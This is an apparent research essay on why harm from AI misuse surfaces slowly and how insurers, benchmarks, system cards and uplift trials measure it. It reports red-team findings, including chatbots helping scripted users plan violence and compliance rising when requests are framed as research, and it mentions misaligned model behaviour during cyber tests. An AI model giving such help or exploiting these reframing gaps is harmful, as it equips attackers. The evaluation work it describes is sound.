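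In 2004, a working party of British actuaries estimated that asbestos claims from 2009 to 2040 would cost insurers £4.7 billion. Its later estimate for the same period was over £9 billion, according to The Actuarial Profession's *UK Asbestos Working Party Update* (2010). The share of people with mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, who claimed compensation had risen from about a third to nearly two-thirds. The update attributes £3.7 billion of the increase to the share of deaths that lead to a claim and only £0.6 billion to new projections of the number of deaths, so most of the increase was unrelated to how long the disease takes to develop. Records of AI harm could shift in the same way if police began to search suspects' chatbot conversations routinely. More old harms would then enter the databases, and an analyst could mistake the added records for a rise in harm or for longer latencies.

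### Correcting the count of cyber incidents

*Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) applied the same reasoning to computer break-ins and similar events at US companies. The hotel chain Marriott suffered a major incident in 2014 that became public only in 2018. Because of such delays, the fall in incidents that databases show over the most recent years may not be real.

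Sangari and Dallal estimate the true number of incidents by dividing the number known so far by the fraction expected to be public by now. If 40% of incidents become public within a year, and a database contains 200 incidents from a month one year ago, the true number for that month is about 500. The 40% is hard to estimate because the data are right-truncated, meaning that incidents not yet public are missing from the database. Sangari and Dallal therefore start with the longest delays, which can be observed only in the oldest incidents, and work down to the shortest, correcting the number of incidents at each step.

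Companies discovered about 8% to 18% of incidents almost immediately, and the rest took much longer to surface. The raw counts in the database fell, but only because of reporting delays. After correcting for those delays, the number of incidents had been rising since 2016.

The method was tested by predicting how many incidents the database would contain a year later. Predictions from data up to December 2017 were close for older incidents but too low for more recent ones, while predictions made a year later were mostly too high. One likely reason is that the delays kept changing. The average delay for quickly discovered incidents rose from under 60 days before 2016 to around 140 days in early 2018.

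Sangari and Dallal corrected for recording delay, since they measured time from the incident. The same division would work for latency if time were measured from the assistance. But someone can usually establish the date of a cyber incident afterwards, whereas the date of the relevant assistance may be lost with an old account.

### The tail has to be assumed

All three methods need the share of cases with delays longer than the record has existed, which right-truncated data cannot supply. Sangari and Dallal found that many versions of their model fitted the observed delays about equally well but gave substantially different estimates of how many delays were longer than those observed. They partly addressed this by adding a penalty for delays of more than ten years. In Hardy's example, the oldest accident year is already complete. When it is not, the insurer needs a "tail factor" for what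 is still to come. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) explicitly requires accident dates that cover a longer period than the longest possible delay.

In the worked example, the chain ladder projects 1,033 harms instead of 1,500. The 2023 assistance has had 3.5 years to cause harm, so the method can project harms from assistance in later years only up to that age. The remaining 467 harms will take longer than 3.5 years to surface, and an analyst can include them only by assuming a tail.

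How much harm is not yet visible depends heavily on the true latency. The table below keeps the yearly doubling and changes only the mean latency. Its last column gives the total number of harms that 462 visible harms would imply at each mean.

| True mean latency | Share visible at the end of 2026 | Mean latency among visible harms | Share the chain ladder would find | Total implied by 462 visible harms |
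|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 6 months | 97% | About 770 |
| 3 years | 31% | 9 months | 69% | 1,500 |
| 10 years | 11% | 11 months | 30% | About 4,100 |

A tenfold difference in true latency changes the visible mean only from 6 to 11 months. Even if the doubling continued indefinitely, the visible mean could not exceed 1/g, or about 17 months, however slow the harms were. The gaps of six months in Pirkkala and eight months in Tumbler Ridge would be unremarkable in any of the three rows.

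With several hundred dated cases, a statistician could tell the three rows apart, but only if latency is exponential. If the mean were one year, most of the 2023 harms would surface within a year, while a ten-year mean would spread them almost evenly over the period. Seaman and colleagues warn that a model can fit the observed delays perfectly and still be wrong about the delays not yet observed, for example when one group has much longer delays than everyone else. With COVID-19, that group might be patients whom ventilators keep alive for a long time, and with AI misuse, it might be people who learn a skill years before they have a motive to use it.

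Suppose the worked example contained another 1,500 cases, all with latencies of at least five years. The visible share would fall from 31% to 15%, but the record at the end of 2026 would contain the same 462 harms with the same dates.

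## Tests of models before release

Incident records contain mostly harms that surfaced quickly, and statistics alone cannot fill in the slow ones. Misuse tests avoid this problem because they do not count harms. A tester sends the model requests and records whether it refuses, grades how useful its answer is, or checks whether it completes a task. The test produces a result within minutes or hours and ends with the session, so it excludes anything a person might do with the answer a month or five years later.

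Some outside groups run such tests on models that are already public.

### Scripted questions about violence

In December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that each scenario used four scripted prompts. Two suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two asked for practical help, such as a map of a particular school and a place to buy a gun. The test produced 720 responses.

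Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude refused in 49 of 72. On the speed of that help, CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that a user can get from a vague impulse to a more detailed plan "within minutes". CCDH also cited the Pirkkala stabbing, whose perpetrator said he had prepared for six months. A four-prompt test could not have revealed such a long period of preparation.

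The results were also soon out of date. Google replied that the testers had used an older model that no longer powered its Gemini chatbot, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. Updating a model affects only its future answers, so people still have the ones they received earlier.

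Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, used an even simpler design for the benchmark it published in July 2026. It sent single questions to 27 models, with no follow-ups and no retries after a refusal, and graded almost 2,500 responses. To judge uplift, the testers used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would find, and graded how much more help the models gave. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond the search results. The models refused around 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, guns and improvised chemical weapons.

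When testers changed the stated purpose of a question from openly harmful to research and left the technical content unchanged, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. This matters for delayed harm because a person who has not yet decided to hurt anyone can give an innocent reason truthfully, as the warehouse worker could have.

Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, calls every figure a lower bound because an ordinary user would rephrase the question after a refusal. The pilot also covered only 26 of roughly 150 types of misuse. The figures are a lower bound on the help a persistent user could get, but the amount of harm also depends on how many people ask with bad intentions and what they do next, which the benchmark does not measure.

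### A fraud in twelve prompts

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built longer tests with advice from law enforcement. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of a chief executive. It divides each crime into six stages: planning, research on the victim, falsification, contact, evasion of detection, and scaling up. Each stage had two prompts, for a total of twelve per test. The testers wrote all twelve in advance and did not adapt them to the model's answers.

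The test produced 20,088 results across 14 models. Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales, one of which measured how directly a criminal could use it. On that scale, a refusal scored 1, a customised draft that still needed work scored 3, and material ready for immediate use scored 4. Of the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. For models modified to remove their safeguards, 22.5% scored 4 or more. As in the terrorism benchmark, innocent-sounding requests got more help than openly criminal ones.

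A real romance scammer may spend months winning a victim's trust, while the test covers the whole crime in one conversation, which can make misuse easier to spot. In one run, a model refused a question about gathering intelligence because the "progression" of earlier questions suggested malicious intent. In another run with the same prompt, it gave technical details. Someone who asked the twelve questions over a year, from several accounts, might never show the model such a progression, but Mai and colleagues did not test this.

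They also had no direct comparison with people using ordinary web search, so experts judged what a search would have found. Trials with human participants can make that comparison.

### Capability tests in a system card

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. In September 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Testing Mythos therefore comes closer to showing what the model can do, while testing Fable shows what the public can get from it.

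In cybersecurity, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, on almost all the tests in the card. These included ExploitBench and a test based on version 147 of the Firefox browser. Anthropic said the two new models had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having this ability, according to MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. The higher threshold, CB-2, is about whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it.

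Capability tests can last longer than a chat, but not nearly as long as some real attacks take to prepare. The evaluator METR, which also tested the new models, rates tasks by how long they take a human. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR's suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. These tasks test general ability rather than misuse, but even the longest is far shorter than the 28 months of preparation behind the XZ backdoor.

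### Why testers do not wait for harm

The best defence of short tests is that they measure a model's abilities, which come before any harm. If a model cannot explain how to make a particular weapon, nobody can use its explanation to make one, even years later. A reliable finding that a model lacks an ability therefore rules out both immediate and delayed harm from that ability.

Testers can also report their findings while the developer can still add safeguards, restrict access or cancel the release. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, these options end on publication because the developer cannot recall the copies.

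The case for testing models before release is stronger when harm takes longer to surface, because waiting for evidence of harm would often mean acting too late. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions that cite AI a "lagging indicator" because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier. In the worked example, a developer who relied on the harm count would have kept giving assistance while more than two-thirds of the resulting harm was still hidden.

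This defence works best when testers find that a model cannot help, provided they tried hard enough to get help from it. Mai and colleagues say that more sophisticated attempts to get around safeguards would probably have produced more help. When a model can help, as Anthropic accepts for CB-1, the test does not measure how many people will use the help, how much damage they will do, or when, and a decision about release still depends on somebody's answers to those questions.

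### From a test score to expected harm

People often infer risk from test scores without explaining how they got from one to the other. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the fraud tests, treats low-scoring answers as creating the same risk as a basic internet search. That may be right, but the tests only scored the text of the answers and did not measure any crimes.

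*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that capability is only one part of a risk assessment, and that assessors must also estimate how often attackers will use the capability and how bad the consequences will be. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill or helps them avoid defences. The damage depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

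Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, even though language models write convincing scam emails. An industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing emails was never what limited the scammers.

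They also mention that criminals may adopt the technology gradually, with the increase still to come. A flat count in the first year fits both explanations. If the first is right, the tests measured an ability that makes little difference, but if the second is right, the tests were an early warning. Distinguishing the two requires later data that separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as the supply of free domains.

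Some predicted harms do not arrive, so a lack of visible harm from a capability does not always mean that the harm is delayed. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying adversarial examples, which are inputs such as images subtly altered to fool an AI system, and have published thousands of papers on them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals had used the technical version of this attack to do damage.

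Risk models make explicit the assumptions that link a benchmark score to harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that no existing cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to concrete threats, such as autonomous ransomware attacks. Early risk models have to rely heavily on expert judgement because there are few precedents. Nuclear regulators use expert judgement in a similar way.

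One published model, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), first estimates the risk of attack scenarios without AI. It then uses results from benchmarks such as Cybench to estimate how AI changes the individual risk factors. It combines these factors in a Bayesian network, a set of quantities connected by probabilities, and draws from the network at random many times to get a range for the expected harm. This shows which assumptions contribute most to the result.

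An analyst checking any such forecast against real events needs to know when the harm should appear as well as how much to expect. Suppose a risk model correctly predicts all 1,500 harms in the worked example. Even a perfect record would contain only 462 of them at the end of 2026. An analyst who ignored latency would conclude that the model had overestimated the harm threefold, and would prefer a model that wrongly predicted a total of only 462. If the analyst then adjusted the better model to match the record, its next forecast would also be too low.

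### When the tests come after the ability

Besides the delay between assistance and damage, there can be an earlier delay between when a model gains a dangerous ability and when a test detects it.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and set a threshold at 5. As models improve, they pass the threshold, and testers may or may not notice. How soon they notice depends on the tests' sensitivity at each level of danger. The chance of having missed the crossing is

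P(miss) = e^(−S)

where S is the sensitivity added up from the threshold to the model's actual level. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, S is 2.5 when the model reaches level 10, and the chance of a miss is about 8%. Now suppose the testers lack the resources to build good tests above level 6, and sensitivity there falls to 0.1. S is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, the chance can exceed 80%. These numbers are illustrations, and the authors explain that real test results are hard to convert into sensitivities.

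Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, brought the simulation closer to real tests by using METR's data on AI performance. In those data, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every seven months. Running a test cost about twice as much when the task took a human twice as long, so the hardest tasks used up most of the budget. Bova assumed that testers short of money would drop those tasks first.

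He then compared two ways of scoring the remaining tasks. With a weighted success rate, which resembles common practice, testers on tight budgets were substantially late to detect that models had passed a threshold, and sometimes never detected it. With METR's method, which fits a curve of success against task length and extrapolates from it, the delays disappeared in the simulation, even on a small budget.

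The simulated models followed the same kind of curve that METR's method assumes, which gave that method an advantage. Bova's threshold was 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours, almost ten times the length of the longest task in METR's suite. Real models might not follow the curve that far. METR describes its uncertainty as often a factor of two in either direction.

MCNAIR's review may describe a real case of tests falling behind. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026, over three months before the Mythos 5.1 card. They asked Anthropic to develop new tests with outside help. An old test can still detect a new model's abilities, so the test's age alone does not show that Anthropic missed anything.

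The delay in detecting a dangerous ability adds to the delay before its harm surfaces. Suppose a released model has such an ability for nine months before a test detects it, people use it at a steady rate, and harm follows with a mean latency of three years. When the test detects the ability, only about 12% of the harm from those nine months has surfaced. Removing the ability then would not prevent the other 88%, and there would have been little sign in the incident record that the test was late.

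### Old answers and new tools

Testers grade an answer against the tools available at the time. In the fraud tests, about 6% of answers scored exactly 3 for usability, which meant a customised draft that still needed refinement. A fraudster who could not finish such a draft in 2025 might keep it and have a better model finish it in 2027. Or he might combine a romance scam script with voice-cloning software, which the text-only tests did not cover. In either case, the answer would have become more dangerous after the test, even if the original grade was correct.

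No known case has followed this path, but the general concern has been raised before. Bova and colleagues note that several dangerous capabilities can be worse together than each would be alone at the same level. To detect this combined effect, testers would have to retest older models alongside newer tools.

They have little incentive to do so. Anthropic released the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November 2026, about ten weeks after the 5.1 models' system card (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Bova and colleagues expect that evaluators will have to divide their time between released models and preparing for the next ones. They doubt that tests after release will quickly change estimates of danger until "surprising and concrete hazards attributable to the new system occur". When harm is delayed, that evidence could take years to appear, and it might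 never appear if nobody traces the damage to the model.

Companies sometimes revise their judgements. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports as well as system cards, and in 2026 it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by its models' own misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. But those incidents came to light quickly and did not involve misuse by customers.

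Safeguards can also change between tests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made the model block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the safeguards had stopped too many harmless ones. Anthropic continued to block requests in fields such as virology and toxicology. A refusal rate measured in July would no longer have described the product in September, even if the model's underlying ability had stayed the same.

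Anyone can retest an old open-weight model because copies remain available. When a company withdraws a closed model, outside researchers lose access, and only the company can check what the model's earlier answers would let someone do with today's tools.

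## Controlled trials of AI assistance

A grader can score a chatbot's answer without knowing whether anyone could use it. In an uplift trial, researchers find out by giving people a task and comparing how well they do with and without AI.

Participants can usually all search the internet, because a would-be offender could too, and a randomly chosen group also gets a chatbot. If participants could choose, the most motivated might pick the chatbot, and nobody could tell whether they did better because of the AI or because they tried harder. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything except access to the AI, so a difference too large to attribute to chance is probably the AI's effect.

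In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, seven of them on misuse. The median study had 110 participants. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons, so the published trials contain only part of what researchers have learned.

### Early trials of planning on paper

In the early trials, people planned or researched an attack but did not carry out any of it. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using the internet and a language model, others using only the internet. OpenAI gave 100 participants research tasks related to creating a biological threat. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, and OpenAI found at most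 a mild gain in accuracy from GPT-4, which could have been due to chance.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses such results as the score with AI divided by the score without it. This ratio was 0.94 in RAND's trial and 1.15 in OpenAI's. In a later Anthropic trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The ratio was 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

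A plan can look good to a grader even if its author could never perform one of the steps. Researchers had to test people in a laboratory to find out what they could do in practice.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest and longest trial of this kind from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

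Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modeled how a laboratory would produce a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but had to work out the methods themselves. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. One was cell culture, which means keeping cells growing in the laboratory. In the table, P is the chance of seeing an advantage for the AI group at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference.

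| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The results for participants who attended regularly look stronger, but they leave out the 25 people who missed too many sessions. Those people may have differed between the groups, so the comparison is no longer fully randomized.

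Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering people, having no effect, or more than doubling their chance of success.

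The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but the actual rates were much lower. At those rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That caution is justified, because the trial would have missed even a tripling about one time in four.

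Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used the chatbots more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. In the AI group, 40% never showed a chatbot a picture of their work.

### What an eight-week limit does

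Data collection stopped on the last day of the trial, so in the main result a participant who needed one more week counts as a failure, just like one who would never have finished. When Hong and colleagues analyzed speed, they treated people who had not finished as right-censored, meaning they might still have succeeded later. But the six-day advantage is an average over the trial period only. Someone still working on the last day is counted as having taken the full length of the trial, however much longer they would have needed.

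A trial's time limit can make AI look more or less important than it is. Suppose everyone can do a task in seven weeks with AI and nine weeks with only the internet. After eight weeks, all of the AI group and none of the internet group have finished, and the AI seems indispensable. Two weeks later, both groups have finished. Now suppose the task takes nine weeks with AI and is impossible without it. After eight weeks nobody has finished, and the AI seems useless.

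An offender who can take three years gains little from AI assistance that saves him two weeks, but a great deal from help with a step he could never have managed alone. An eight-week trial cannot reliably show which of these two kinds of help the AI provided.

Partial progress hints at what participants might have done with more time. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning, where the AI group lost the lead it had held on every earlier step. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, but nobody observed the participants after 22 August.

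One reason for that seems to be bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the cloning task, only 29 had a plan that could have worked on their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The chatbots had often recommended the wrong plan, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

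Some participants who got stuck in August 2025 might therefore get the right answer by taking the same notes to a newer model. Nobody has tested whether any of the 153 could do this, and a newer model would not help with steps that failed for lack of manual skill. But the trial measured only what people could do with the models of one summer, and a patient offender can wait for better ones. Anthropic and OpenAI released the newest models in the trial in August, too late for most of the participants' work.

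The rules also excluded much of what would lead to delayed harm. Participants could not study the subject at home or use the chatbots outside the sessions. The researchers did not test how much skill people kept after the trial, or whether anyone continued the work. They left out finding materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real offender would have to do. The participants were paid volunteers with no known wish to hurt anyone. An offender might give up sooner without the pay, or keep going for years because he cares about the result.

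### Novices answering questions at a computer

A second study with mostly the same generation of models found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems to solve at a computer, drawn from eight sets of test questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding problems.

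The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This headline figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to roughly three and a half times its level without AI, and this ratio is the one comparable to Active Site's 1.42. With AI, the novices also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

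The kind of task probably explains much of the gap between the studies. When the task is to answer a question, a model can produce the whole answer and the person only has to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. In the laboratory, a person still has to carry out the work by hand, even when the model's answer is correct. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

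The studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored many separate answers, so their estimate is based on plenty of data. Active Site's main outcome required the same person to complete three difficult tasks, and only nine people did. Someone with a 50% chance at each of three independent tasks has a 12.5% chance of completing all three, and a small trial can easily miss an improvement in an outcome that rare.

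The AI made no clear difference on one set of problems, for which Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key research paper. The internet group scored 0.582 and the AI group scored 0.534. The researchers suspect that the AI would have helped mainly by finding that paper. An offender who already has the right document may gain less from a chatbot than one who does not know where to look.

Ten of the participants took part for two months, working through a series of separate problems and alternating between AI and no AI. The researchers scored each answer soon after, so the two months were not a follow-up period. If a participant learned something from a chatbot on Monday and used it on Tuesday without one, Tuesday's better answer would raise the score for working without AI. Lasting skill would then make the AI look less helpful, even though it is one of the effects that matter most for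 delayed harm.

### Trials with models from 2026

The newest published trials again test written plans. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes one uplift trial on virology protocols and another on catastrophic biological scenarios. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that participants' protocols averaged 4.3 critical mistakes with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the trial on catastrophic scenarios, no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by AI.

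The higher number for Opus 4.6 than for its predecessor suggests that chance or differences between participants play a large part.

No comparable hands-on trial with models from 2026 has been published, in large part because such trials take so long. In a post for METR (2026), one of Active Site's collaborators writes that the trial took four people more than a year, while AI companies have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also said that companies update models too often for every version to be tested with people.

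The post proposes running large trials about twice a year, or one continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. Companies would rely on quicker tests between trials. The author accepts that a model might turn out to be too helpful after its release, and considers a few months of higher risk tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards. This reasoning works if any harm comes quickly. If harm is delayed, tighter safeguards stop new assistance, but people keep what they learned before the change.

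### From a laboratory task to later harm

Researchers can't run a trial in which the outcome is a real attack, so they measure something harmless that resembles part of one. This is a *surrogate outcome*, an early, measurable result used in place of the later one that matters.

A driving test, for example, uses half an hour on the road as a surrogate for years of safe driving. Crash records can show whether people who pass have fewer crashes than people who fail. Even if they do, a driving school could raise its pass rate by practising only the examiner's favourite routes, without making its pupils crash any less often. Anyone who judges schools by their pass rates therefore needs to know whether schools that raise their pass rates also reduce their pupils' crashes.

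A laboratory task would need similar evidence before researchers could use it as a surrogate for later harm. They would have to show that people who can complete the task are more likely to cause harm, and that harm rises when AI enables more people to complete it. There are no data on either point. The case for using the task rests on the plausible argument that somebody who cannot do the laboratory work cannot make the weapon.

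That argument has two gaps. Someone who succeeds at the task may still cause no harm, because they lack materials, premises or a motive. And even if a trial finds no uplift in the laboratory, AI could contribute to harm in other ways, for instance by helping an offender choose a target or avoid the police.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns in general against narrow measures that are easy to score but miss the real question. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking such measures by testing whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on the task of concern. Researchers would describe each task by features such as the expertise it needs, its time horizon and how easily others could detect it, then calculate how similar the two tasks are. They would repeat this for many pairs of tasks, measuring uplift on both tasks in each pair.

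The proposed standard is a correlation of at least 0.25. At 0.25, differences in uplift on the safe task account for only about 6% of the differences in uplift on the task it is meant to predict. Researchers also cannot ethically measure performance on the most dangerous tasks, so they would have to validate the method on milder ones and assume that the relationship still holds for the most dangerous. Even a perfect prediction of uplift on another task would not show whether or when anyone goes on to do harm.

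### Uplift as a standard measure

Vaccaro and colleagues want companies to report uplift as routinely as test scores. They mainly argue that red-teaming ends as soon as harmful content appears, so it does not test whether a person could use that content or whether a web search would have served as well. They found few public studies of uplift, and most of those had no publicly released data.

They recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Testing the AI alone shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's output, which was an important question in the computer-based study. They also suggest using results from past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running trials with people only for spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. This would save time, but the Active Site trial shows how wrong such predictions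 can be. Models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, and forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did.

Their ratio should be reported with the trial's time limit. When nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. If a task took seven weeks with AI and nine without, an eight-week trial would give an infinite ratio and a ten-week trial would give a ratio of 1, so the warning would be a result of the trial's length.

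Researchers disagree about which statistical threshold these trials should use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of P below 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect, because weak findings often fail to replicate. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore keep the usual threshold of 0.05 and ask for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Their case is stronger when harm is delayed, because a model wrongly judged safe could go undetected for years.

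Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. They say researchers should decide beforehand how much uplift would be acceptable and show that the data rule out more. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. Active Site's result is reassuring by that standard, since its interval ends at 2.62, but it would not be if a doubling were already too much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot study from 2025, rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies altogether and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do.

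### Following participants for longer

No published uplift trial is known to have checked on participants after the last session. The comparison tables in Vaccaro and colleagues' paper and in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* list each study's design, sample size and results, but neither has a column for follow-up.

Vaccaro and colleagues ask funders to pay for studies that follow users from one generation of models to the next. Such studies could show whether people get more out of chatbots with practice, and whether a new model gets them past a point where an old one failed. They would come closer than any study so far to testing what a patient offender could do with AI assistance over time.

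The trial could not measure attack rates, however. Even if Active Site had followed all 153 participants for ten years and none had harmed anyone, a sample that size would have ruled out only rates above about 2%, and nobody expects a rate that high among students. The researchers would also have had to monitor people suspected of nothing, which would be hard to justify for so little information.

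Tracking participants' skills is easier to defend. Researchers could invite both groups back after a year and give them harmless tasks, first without AI to see what they remember and then with the newest models. Participants would have to agree to this at the start, and an ethics board would have to consider whether repeated practice in sensitive techniques is wise. Active Site already had ethics board approval and advice from biosecurity experts on whether to publish.

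Keeping the internet group from using AI would be harder. Its members were free to use chatbots once the trial ended on 22 August 2025, and researchers cannot ask people to avoid AI for years. Even during the trial, four of the 76 reported occasionally using AI for their work. A follow-up after one year would compare people who had eight weeks of AI help in the laboratory with people who may have started using it for the same purpose two months later. It could still show whether the head start lasted.

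The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. According to the METR post, most of the costs are fixed, and the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well. A few days of retesting should cost much less than another eight weeks, although some participants would be impossible to find or unwilling to return.

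## Usage records held by AI companies

AI companies hold records of conversations with their customers, some of whom want to hurt people, whereas volunteers in an uplift trial have no known wish to do so. After an attack, the police usually have to reconstruct the preparation from what the offender left behind, but the company may have a dated record of it, made as it happened and in the offender's own words.

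Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have traditionally reconstructed secret weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. An outside investigator could hardly have dated the assistance and the test so precisely.

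Companies' records also cover all their users, including those who have not done any harm yet. Slow cases are therefore right-censored rather than missing, meaning that the user is in the records but the harm has not happened yet. A company could in principle take everyone who got dangerous help in 2024 and find out in 2030 what they had done with it. No company is known to have published such a follow-up, and the procedures that companies describe end much earlier.

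### From an automated flag to the police

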